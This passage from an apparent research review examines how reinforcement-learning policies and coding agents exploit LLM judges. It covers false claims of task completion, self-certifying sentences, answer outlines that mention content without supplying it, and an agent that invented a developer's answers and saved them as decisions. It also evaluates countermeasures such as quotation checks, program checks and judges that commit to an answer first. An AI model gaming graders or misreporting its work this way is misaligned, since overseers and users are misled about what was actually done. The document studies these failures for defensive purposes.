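- Training on runs by 2024 models and testing on newer ones gave an AUROC of 0.73.
- Half of the runs in the most suspicious 10% were false alarms.
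- The confident rewriting that fooled the judges also fooled the classifier, in 10 of 50 cases. A policy trained against it could probably escape by changing its vocabulary.

A similar classifier reached 0.95 on AppWorld, but its task was to separate false successes from honest failures. It predicted whether a failing agent would admit the failure, not whether a run had failed.

### Coding sessions and a lost login

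Benchmarks use artificial tasks, so the rates measured on them may not apply to ordinary work. *SWE-chat* is a public collection of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Researchers searched 8,600 sessions, drawn from this collection and their own use of agents, for cases where an agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was.

The judge, Claude Opus 5, had instructions to list the agent's statements about the work, look for the evidence behind each one, and flag any that the record contradicted. It also had to flag claims to have verified something the agent had never checked. A second model then argued against every finding the judge considered severe, meaning that the false claim was flagrant or had serious consequences. Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions.

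In one of these cases, an agent was supposed to interview a developer about design choices, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and saved these answers as the developer's decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

The 1.8% is not comparable with Advani's 45%, because it counts only severe cases and is a share of all sessions, not just failed ones. Advani's false successes are 6% of all 9,876 customer-service runs. The researchers in the 1.8% study also had no ground truth beyond the record of each session, and they found omissions harder to spot than false statements. Their method suggests that a judge may do better when told to compare each claim with the evidence than when asked for one verdict on the whole run.

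A false report can also be an honest mistake. In a small test of browser agents, Llama 3.3 70B had to log in to a website. After entering the name and password, it correctly noted that a "Logout" link meant the login had worked. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and reported success because the page now showed a "Login" link. The model failed this task but reported success in 34 of 89 runs, although the rate ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions.

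The same tester gave four tasks to two other models, in 160 runs total. The agents failed but reported success in 91 runs, and never reported a failure. But when the tester deleted the login cookies partway through the login task, Mistral Small, one of the two models, reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. An agent may need a visible sign of failure, such as the return of the login page, before it reports one. A grader that reads only the final message cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate misstatement, and both can earn the same reward.

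### What developers report

Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer that it was unsure of. The company also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Both behaviours produce self-assessments that a grader should not trust, though neither is the same as claiming to have finished a task.

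How often agents make false claims probably depends on the task. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents overselling their work on tasks that are very difficult or whose results are hard to check. The researcher acknowledges that the problem is probably more common and more visible in such use than in typical use. A low rate of false claims on coding tasks with clear tests may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in research or other open-ended work, where graders also have the least independent evidence.

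### Judges that agree with self-reports they never saw

Another finding looks like anchoring but has a different cause. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared what 25 models said about themselves with how they behaved. Each model answered 300 questionnaire items, 30 times each, about habits such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and the answers were used to score it on five traits. Each model also responded to 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 responses on the same traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

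The models' self-descriptions hardly matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user, organising the answer and engaging with the request, the self-descriptions correlated much more strongly with the judges' ratings (0.53) than with the human ratings (0.18).

The judges can't have anchored on the models' descriptions of themselves, because every questionnaire item came in a fresh conversation and the judges saw only the responses to the user prompts. A shared bias is more likely. Contreras suggests that training gives models a common picture of a helpful assistant, which shapes how they describe themselves. The same picture could influence how judges rate other models. Differences in length and formatting don't explain the result, since the self-reports still correlated with the judges' ratings after Contreras controlled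 for them.

The evidence for a shared bias is thin. The difference between judges and people was significant on one of five traits (p = 0.04), with no correction for testing several traits. Averaged over all five, self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.13, barely more than with the human ratings. The human ratings were also noisier, but correcting for this raised their correlation with self-reported responsiveness only to 0.26.

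If the bias is real, hiding a policy's self-assessment from the judge would not remove it. The human raters mostly did not agree with the judges, so when a judge agrees with a policy's self-assessment, that is weak evidence that either is right.

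## Reinforcement learning experiments on models that certify their own work

Some policies have learned to exploit a grader's trust in self-assessments within a few hundred training steps. In one run, a keyword search found claims of correctness or compliance in three quarters of the policy's answers. Such claims stayed rare in other runs with a different grader or starting point. Leng and colleagues found a mild form of this effect, overconfidence, after training against a biased reward model. In later studies, policies wrote whole sentences declaring their work complete.

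### Why one sentence can pay on every criterion

Most of these experiments use rubric rewards, which depend on the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. The sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria" bears on every criterion, while a sentence of real content usually bears on only one or two. Wang and colleagues' judge gave no explanations, so it did not have to identify the passage supporting each verdict.

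Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria and an answer meets five. A correct explanation that satisfies a sixth raises the reward by 0.05. A general claim of compliance, which takes no knowledge of the subject to write, raises the expected reward by 0.075 if it makes the judge 10 percentage points more likely to credit each of the 15 unmet criteria. The same claim adds less when fewer criteria are unmet, and would add only 0.005 if the answer already met 19.

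Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method in most of these studies, compares each answer with other answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, and some versions divide this difference by the spread of the rewards. If two of eight answers contain a claim and get 0.9 while the other six get 0.6, the average is 0.675 and the advantages are +0.225 and −0.075. Training then makes every word of the two higher-scoring answers more probable, because each answer gets a single reward for its whole text. The same claim can appear in answers to thousands of questions, so training can reinforce it across all of them, whereas the content that deserves credit differs from question to question.

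### Claims in three quarters of the answers

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a small student model for reinforcement learning, both using a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student learned to reproduce complete answers written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers without seeing the rubric and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both students then trained on science and technology questions from RubricHub Science, with rubric scores from Qwen3-32B as the reward.

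The researchers searched the answers for references to the rubric and for statements about their own correctness, structure or length. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the search flagged 75.2% of the SFT student's answers and 1.7% of the distilled student's. The Boltzmann answer that described a derivation without giving one came from the SFT student.

They then sent the flagged answers back to Qwen3-32B with stricter instructions. The judge could not give credit just because an answer claimed to be correct or compliant, and it had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without providing one. The results for 4,096 answers by the SFT student were as follows.

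| Stage of scoring | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| Regrading by the stricter judge | 0.422 |
| After the check on quotations | 0.404 |

Only the 3,082 flagged answers were regraded, and they lost an average of 0.57 points each. The distilled student's mean score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged so few of its answers that more than 98% automatically kept their original scores. The small drop confirms that claims were rare, but it doesn't show how the other answers would have scored with the stricter judge.

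Part of the SFT student's large drop may also have come from the stricter judge withdrawing credit for vague or incomplete content unrelated to the claims. Regrading a sample of unflagged answers would have shown how much harsher that judge was in general.

A separate evaluation did apply strict grading to every answer, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 500 questions held out from training. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter students scored 0.815 (SFT) and 0.829 (distilled), and the 3-billion-parameter students scored 0.682 (SFT) and 0.735 (distilled). These gaps are far smaller than the one between 0.404 and 0.889. However, the judge, the questions and possibly the training checkpoints differed between the two comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini could withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that it had found a shortcut. The evidence that the claims spread is therefore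 stronger than the evidence for how much undeserved credit they earned.

The original scores also weakened the training signal. At step 600, all eight of the SFT student's answers got full marks in 41.2% of the groups. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, so apart from length penalties and similar terms, the student could no longer learn anything from those questions. If it had left out a derivation, it had no incentive to write one.

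### Why the starting point mattered

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces. If 1% of the answers in a batch of 4,096 contain a claim of compliance, the judge has about 41 chances to reward it. If the rate is one in 100,000, a claim appears about once in 24 batches.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the student may have learned to make these claims during SFT. The teacher had instructions to maximise its rubric score, so its answers may have contained statements of compliance along with real content. A student that copied these answers would have started reinforcement learning already making such statements, and the judge would then have rewarded them. The distilled student never learned to reproduce a complete teacher answer.

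This explanation is plausible, but the same instructions told the teacher not to mention the rubric, points or scoring. A teacher that followed them could still have written that its answer covered the full derivation, but not that it met "the rubric criteria". The published results include no count of such claims in the teacher's answers, so it is unclear how much there was to copy.

In a second run, the teacher's instructions were to write a complete answer based on the rubric, with no mention of maximising a score. The SFT student learned a different trick, writing outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "Provide a quantitative example" of wear and to "Discuss the performance implications", but did neither. The judge gave this answer 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for answers with at least five bullet points of this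 kind flagged 42.6% of the student's output, and regrading cut the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some of the flagged answers may have been legitimate, since good practical advice can also consist of instructions.

An outline works much like self-assessment, because it names the required content without supplying it, but it contains no verdict on itself. Changing the teacher's instructions changed the form of the exploit but did not remove it, which suggests that the cause is the judge accepting a mention of the content in place of the content. The distilled student again produced few flagged answers, although it had the same judge.

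SFT also made the students' word choices less varied, and longer SFT often led to smaller gains from reinforcement learning. A student that struggles to improve its content may have more to gain from exploiting the judge, but no experiment here tested this. The comparison of exploits covers only the two prepared students, with no model that went straight into reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether SFT created the problem or distillation prevented it.

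### Claims that break the answer

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) provides evidence on models without such preparation. Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against several graders. Two of these, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, compare a pair of answers by reading them. Liu and Wang's own grader, ReVeR, scores one answer at a time and can run Python programs. Its two versions share a judge but write their rubrics differently.

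They tested the policies on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Accuracy in the table is the share of prompts whose answers met every requirement.

| Grader used in training | Answers ending in a summary or self-assessment | Of these, explicit claims of compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10 | 1 | 72.1% |
| Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 75.0% |
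| Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 63.4% |
| ReVeR, first version | 15 | 2 | 76.0% |
| ReVeR, second version | 23 | 2 | 76.0% |

The Rubric-ARM policy made one explicit claim in 541 answers at the start of training and 56 at the end. A policy can therefore develop the habit without SFT on a rubric-aware teacher's answers and without making such claims often at the start.

The policy's accuracy on IFEval fell by almost nine points because of the text it added to its answers. IFEval also has a looser check, which retests versions of the answer with the first line, the last line, or bold and italic marks removed. On this check, the policy scored 75.4%, slightly above the starting model's 74.5%. It could still follow the instructions about as well as before, but the text it added around its answers broke them. For example, if a user asks for a reply that ends with a particular phrase, and the policy then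 adds a sentence certifying that the reply meets every requirement, that sentence is false because the reply no longer ends with the phrase.

On MulDimIF, a second benchmark of 1,200 prompts, the number of answers with a statement of compliance rose from 14 to 228, and accuracy fell from 51.7% to 39.3%. Yet the same policy's score rose from 52.9 to 62.0 on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers to difficult user requests. That score alone would have made the training look successful, although most of the gain disappeared when the scoring corrected for style.

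Rubric-ARM was the more accurate of the two reading judges on preference tests, picking the preferred answer 66.3% of the time on average, against 63.9% for Rubric-RM. These tests use a fixed set of answers, so they don't measure how accurate a grader remains when a policy keeps searching for answers that the grader rewards. Training with a judge that has no tools doesn't always produce self-certification on this scale, since the Rubric-RM policy didn't reach it, although that policy's statements of compliance on MulDimIF rose from 14 to 47. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so a repeat with either grader might give a different result.

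The training method also seems to matter. In another experiment, Rubric-ARM picked the best and worst of eight answers by the starting model, and the policy then trained on these pairs with DPO. The policy's accuracy rose to 73.9%. The published counts of claims don't cover this policy, but a likely reason for the better result is that the DPO pairs came from the starting model, which hardly ever claimed compliance. GRPO takes new answers from the updated policy throughout training, so a habit that earns a small reward early on can appear in more of those answers and be reinforced further.

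### When tests supply only part of the reward

The fastest reported change occurred in a pilot experiment that *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes in two sentences of an appendix. When an agent with 8 billion parameters was trained on a mixture of test results and a judge's scores, "fabricated completion" rose from 31% to 78% within 10 training steps. The appendix doesn't define the term, identify the judge or give the weights of the test results and scores, so the figures are weak evidence about the cause.

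Tests don't always prevent this, even though a false claim can't make a failing program pass. They affect GRPO only when some attempts at a task do better on them than others. If a policy has a 5% chance of solving a task, all eight of its attempts fail about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). With a simple pass-or-fail test, those attempts then differ only in the judge's score, and a judge as lenient as Advani's would reward the false reports.

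This mechanism would explain the pilot's result, though nobody has shown that it was at work there. In their main software experiments, Chen and colleagues used tests rather than an LLM judge to decide success. An attempt succeeded only if the previously failing tests now passed and the other tests still passed.

### Rules against self-praise

One simple countermeasure is to penalize self-praise. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the model misled the judge with statements such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric, requiring the response to be free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation" and to be complete, with no unfinished last sentence.

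The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise, so failing the criterion against self-praise reduced the reward to 0. In a weighted rubric, the same failure would lose only that criterion's weight, and self-praise would still raise the total score if it gained more than that on other criteria. Without the criterion against self-praise, however, an all-or-nothing reward strengthens the incentive to claim that all requirements are met. An answer with two unmet criteria gets no reward unless the judge is wrong about both, and such a claim can influence both verdicts.

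He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give only examples, not frequencies. In one example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. With the extra criteria, the policy wrote five jokes and stopped. Without them, it added a note after each joke about the requirements the joke met, and a paragraph explaining that the whole set complied. It then revised one joke and began to repeat the entire answer, notes included.

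They also trained the judge, first on about 5,000 prompts with human experts' verdicts and explanations, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the experts on about 14,000 more. Its agreement with people, measured by an F1 score, rose from 0.515 to 0.728. Policies trained against the improved judge seemed less prone to exploit it, though the evidence is again an example. Asked for a party invitation with exactly five exclamation marks, the policy trained against the original judge wrote the invitation, then a muddled count of its exclamation marks, then several rewritten versions. The policy trained against the improved judge wrote only one invitation, though it still used too many exclamation marks.

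A judge can enforce a rule against self-praise more easily than it can verify the praise, because it only has to notice the praise. But the rule covers only wording its writers anticipated. Banning "very verbose" self-evaluation may leave room for a short claim, and the answer outlines in Wang and colleagues' second run contain no praise. A broader ban on statements about the work would also punish useful ones, such as a warning that the policy could not verify a step.

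Most rubrics contain few penalties. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether statements are true or require something to be absent carried 8.6%. With rubrics like these, an extra sentence of self-praise usually doesn't lower the policy's reward.

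### Asking the judge for quotations

A developer can also ask the judge to show what it is giving credit for, instead of banning claims. Wang and colleagues wrote their most detailed prompt of this kind for GPT-4o-mini. For each criterion, the judge must say whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met, and whether the answer really supports it once text aimed at the grader is set aside. The prompt lists several kinds of such text, including self-certification, plans that the answer never carries out and keywords repeated from the criteria.

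When a criterion depends on evidence in a particular place, the judge must quote the exact words and give their line number, and a script checks that the words appear on that line. Criteria about the response as a whole need no quotation. To protect honest answers that happen to praise themselves, the prompt also tells the judge that a self-certifying sentence "must not erase genuine evidence elsewhere".

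The script prevents the judge from inventing quotations, but it can't check whether they prove the point. "The final Boltzmann distribution is derived" is a real sentence from an answer that derives nothing, and it would pass an exact-match check. The judge still has to notice that the derivation is missing.

The regrading figures fit this, since almost all of the correction came from the judge changing its verdicts. The stricter judge lowered the SFT student's mean score by 0.407, and the check on quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. The new prompt both warned the judge about unsupported claims and made it look for supporting text, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

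In this study, the stricter judges only graded answers after the fact. Using one of them to supply the reward would have created an incentive for the policy to write passages that sound like evidence when quoted on their own. A judge that grades existing answers well might therefore lose some of its advantage when used in training.

### Criteria that a program can check

Some criteria allow a check that doesn't depend on a judge's reading at all. ReVeR divides its rubrics into hard rules, which an answer either meets or fails, and principles, which get a score from 0 to 100. For a rule about something computable, such as a word limit, the judge is supposed to write a short program and base its verdict on the output. The total score is

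S = (hard rules met) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

The second part is always less than 1, so an impressive tone can't make up for failing one hard rule that another answer meets. The judge also has instructions to count a requirement as unmet when there isn't enough evidence for it.

Liu and Wang illustrate the difference with a prompt that asks for a response containing the letter p at least 15 times. The first response has 16 and the second has 13. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and preferred the first response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge had nearly the same rule but preferred the second response in all six of its comparisons, and in one it stated that only the second response had enough p's.

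The low number of claims under ReVeR fits the idea that program checks discourage self-certification, but ReVeR also differs from the other graders in scoring answers separately, giving a verdict on each criterion and putting hard rules first. The Rubric-RM policy, trained without program checks, also made only one explicit claim on IFEval. Switching off the Python tool and leaving the rest of ReVeR unchanged would better isolate the effect of program checks.

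Researchers have made such a comparison for a different grader, but not for training a policy against it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images. For criteria with a definite right value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the answer, and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. A claim such as "My answer is correct" contains no value for the program to compare. The researchers also ruled out a loophole in which the language model would judge a whole criterion itself and pass the program only "true" or "false".

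They tested the grader on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, 250 of each type, with and without the program's check. The table gives the false-positive rates.

| Type of bad answer | With program check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in both cases, so the check reduced errors while leaving those grades almost unaffected. The reductions were modest, though, and the grader still credited 18% of the criteria on the answers written to fool it. The rate was 21.4% on criteria with a program check and 13.7% on those the language model judged directly. The two groups covered different kinds of requirement, so this difference doesn't mean that the check made things worse. But a program is only as reliable as the value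 it receives, and here a language model still had to extract that value from a misleading answer.

When Yu and colleagues let the language model see the correct value, the false-positive rate on the misleading answers rose from 18.0% to 22.4%. They suggest that the model copies the correct answer or anchors on it instead of reporting what the response contains. Hiding even true information from the grader can therefore help.

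### Exploitation without self-certification

A policy can exploit a judge heavily without praising its own output. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with rubrics from the collection Wang and colleagues used. They used GPT-4o-mini as the weaker judge, GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger one, and a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as a reference.

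At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit. They calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Training larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the weaker judge in medicine produced a similar rise.

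In medicine, the policy trained with the weaker judge reached its best score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, even though the training reward from its own judge had continued to rise.

A language model then sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the judge's error:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole.
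- In 35%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic.

Self-certification is not among the categories, but the study sorted cases by the structure of the judge's error and didn't search the answers for claims about themselves. If an answer said it had explained a mechanism and the judge accepted that statement as the explanation, the case could belong in the second group. The study is good evidence that policies can exploit a judge in other ways, but weaker evidence that these policies did not praise themselves.

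Several differences could explain why self-certification was so prominent in Wang and colleagues' run but not in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies went straight into reinforcement learning, without first being trained to copy answers from a teacher that had seen the rubric. Their judges explained each verdict, whereas Wang and colleagues' judge returned only a list. Wang and colleagues' judge may also have been more lenient. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison on science questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the same series as that judge, wrongly credited 31% of all criteria, compared with 20% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

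A judge that rewards empty claims does not always teach a model to make them. Wang and colleagues' distilled student trained against the same judge that gave full marks to empty claims, yet it rarely made any. Most of the policies in these studies have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so their rates are a poor guide to how often a frontier model would develop the habit.

### Selection and intent

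Reinforcement learning can teach a policy to claim that incomplete work is complete without deliberate deception, because training makes high-scoring sentences more frequent even if the policy has no representation of a grader. The deception would be deliberate if the policy internally represented its work as incomplete and said otherwise to mislead the grader.

The wording of a claim doesn't show whether a model knows it is being graded. The SFT student wrote that its response met "the rubric criteria", although its own prompt contained no rubric. Selection alone could have made the phrase common once a few answers containing it scored well.

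The evidence of intent would be stronger if a policy made claims mainly when its work was incomplete, stopped making them when it had reason to believe that nobody would grade the answer, or had an internal state that marked the work as unfinished while its text said it was finished. None of these studies tested for the second or third. Wang and colleagues' data can't establish the first either, because they regraded only the answers that contained claims and didn't measure how complete the others were.

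## Self-play training and judges that answer before they grade

A rule against self-praise can only remove explicit claims. An answer that makes none still implies that its conclusion is right. In an example from Haosen Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small model in training had to work out how many pictures three children had drawn in total. It correctly calculated that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Its judge, a model nearly five times larger, accepted the answer.

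The implicit claim to be right is equally common in right and wrong answers, so in the terms of the earlier Bayes example, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence. A judge with a reference answer can compare its total with the solution's. Without one, the judge has to work out the total itself, and the easiest place to start is the solution it is grading.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 misgraded answers to simple maths problems it could solve when asked separately. On ten maths questions, it judged a wrong answer to be right in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced these errors to 6, but its own working often repeated exactly the mistake in the answers it had been shown. The errors fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and was then given that solution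 as a reference for grading.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when training exploits this weakness. The main experiment used self-play, in which one model is both policy and judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems from GSM8K, then graded them without a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same problem and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Each run had two such rounds. A hidden check compared the final answers with the known solutions but did not affect grading or training.

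Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by switching off its usual reasoning and requiring a short answer in a fixed format. On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

Because the same model wrote and graded the answers, training might have just made the judge more lenient. Zhou therefore took a subset of 128 problems and had the original, untrained model grade the wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic.

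A control run also used DPO but chose the preference pairs by true correctness. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. In the matching run, which chose pairs by the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO itself.

### Where the gap comes from

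A judge passes right answers that it doesn't reject and wrong answers that it mistakenly accepts:

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the amount by which the judge overstates the policy's performance:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

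The table applies this to 1,000 answers, using the average accuracy and the judge's error rates from one of the three runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 209 | 202 |
| Right answers accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong answers | 791 | 798 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 723 |
| All answers accepted | 716 | 918 |

Before training, the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. After training, it was 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716. The average over all three runs was 0.735. Nearly all of the increase from 0.507 to 0.716 comes from the 208 extra wrong answers that the judge accepted.

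The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy, which is its value when the judge accepts everything. Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, but it follows from arithmetic if accuracy and pass rate come from the same answers. The empirical result is how close training brought the gap to this limit, which was 0.791 at the starting accuracy. The bound is still useful for estimating how far a judge could overstate a policy's accuracy, which is up to 80 percentage points for a policy that is right 20% of the time but only 10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

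### Other judges and panels

Zhou also tested whether different judges would catch these errors by giving the answers to models that had played no part in the training. The table shows their false-positive rates in the same run as above.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
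| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did, yet it passed 55% of the wrong answers, and 65% on average over the three runs. It was barely stricter than Llama alone. If the judges had erred independently, they would all have accepted 0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568, or 47%, of the wrong answers. The other 8 points come from their tendency to accept the same wrong answers. The larger problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers that the panel would have done poorly even if their errors had been independent.

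Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou attributes this to every judge responding to how plausible an answer looks. If so, no voting rule can help much, because a policy that learns to write more plausible errors wins more votes from all of them.

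Judges also share errors when there is no candidate answer to mislead them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The majority of 100 human annotators supplied the right label. Kohli measured how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

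where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. It was right 72.0% of the time, whereas a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates gave about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall on any of the datasets.

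Agreement among all the judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed.

### Committing to an answer first

A judge that accepts a wrong answer may be anchoring on it or may be unable to solve the problem. Zhou's second bound helps distinguish the two. If a judge solves each problem independently and accepts the policy's answer only when the two answers match, it can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself. Its false-positive rate is therefore at most 1 − its solving accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong.

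Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it could reason without seeing the policy's answer, so if it judged independently, its false-positive rate should have been at most 0.07. Zhou then showed the judge the policy's answer and told it to recompute the solution itself and reject the answer if uncertain. Its false-positive rate was 0.719, which is 0.649 above that limit, so its verdicts depended on the answer it had been shown.

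Zhou proves that the information passed from the policy's answer into the judge's "own" solution is at least twice the square of the excess, here 2 × 0.649² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) This figure assumes that the judge solved the problem and compared the results, as instructed. A judge that skipped the solving and graded the answer on how it looked would show the same excess. Staying under the limit also doesn't rule out anchoring. If a judge solves only half of the problems, the limit is 0.5, and the judge could anchor heavily without exceeding it.

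The fix was to make the judge write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. About 90 of the 128 answers in this test were wrong, so 0.012 is probably a single mistake. In a larger test, the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the policy's answers. The false-positive rates were nearly the same (0.012 and 0.010), and the judge accepted 97% of the right answers.

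Both prompts ask the judge to solve the problem, yet their results differ greatly. A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it, including the policy's solution, so a judge told to recompute can follow that solution line by line and repeat its mistake, as GPT-4 did in 2023. It can also find the right total and still reason its way to accepting the wrong one, much as Brown and colleagues' judges deferred to the expert after checking the work. The other prompt requires the policy's answer to match the judge's, so once the judge has written "My answer: 41", an answer of 31 fails.

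Zhou concludes that it matters whether the judge commits to an answer, not whether it can see the policy's answer. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the amount of reasoning may also have differed. The ordinary judge had to reply with scores and an explanation in at most 256 tokens. Without its usual reasoning, the same model solved only about 30% of these 128 problems as a policy, yet as a judge that committed first it wrote the right answer 97% of the time. The committing judge must therefore have had room to work the problems out, and the description of the two prompts doesn't show that the recomputing judge had as much room. Zheng and colleagues' small test also suggests that hiding the policy's answer while the judge solves the problem adds some protection.

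*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on three sets of tasks. Whether a judge could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it graded an answer to that problem correctly. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases, after controlling for whether the graded answer was right. It rose by about 0.35 on average when the judges received their own earlier answers as references, although they reasoned step by step with or without them. The judges evidently did not make full use of their problem-solving ability when they graded without these references.

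Zhou also used the independent check as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

### How far the result reaches

With normal reasoning, the policy was right 84% of the time and the gap after self-play was only 0.086. The judge was still unreliable and accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but only 16.4% of answers were wrong, so the gap was small (0.164 × 0.54 ≈ 0.09). The same judge could leave a much larger gap on hard problems, where it would have many more errors to accept. On TruthfulQA, where the policy was right 89% of the time, the judge slightly understated the policy's accuracy.

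In programming tasks, a policy can be exposed even when no one suppresses its reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and Zhou used the same model as the judge and selected programs it approved. Choosing from all 16 instead of taking one at random raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The experiment involved no training, so selection alone can exploit a judge.

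When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the effect appeared in only three of five runs. In those three, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, with no real change in accuracy. Rewarding the independent check kept the judge's errors near zero in all three runs that used it, but one of these had the same random seed as a run in which the pass rate had not risen even without the reward.

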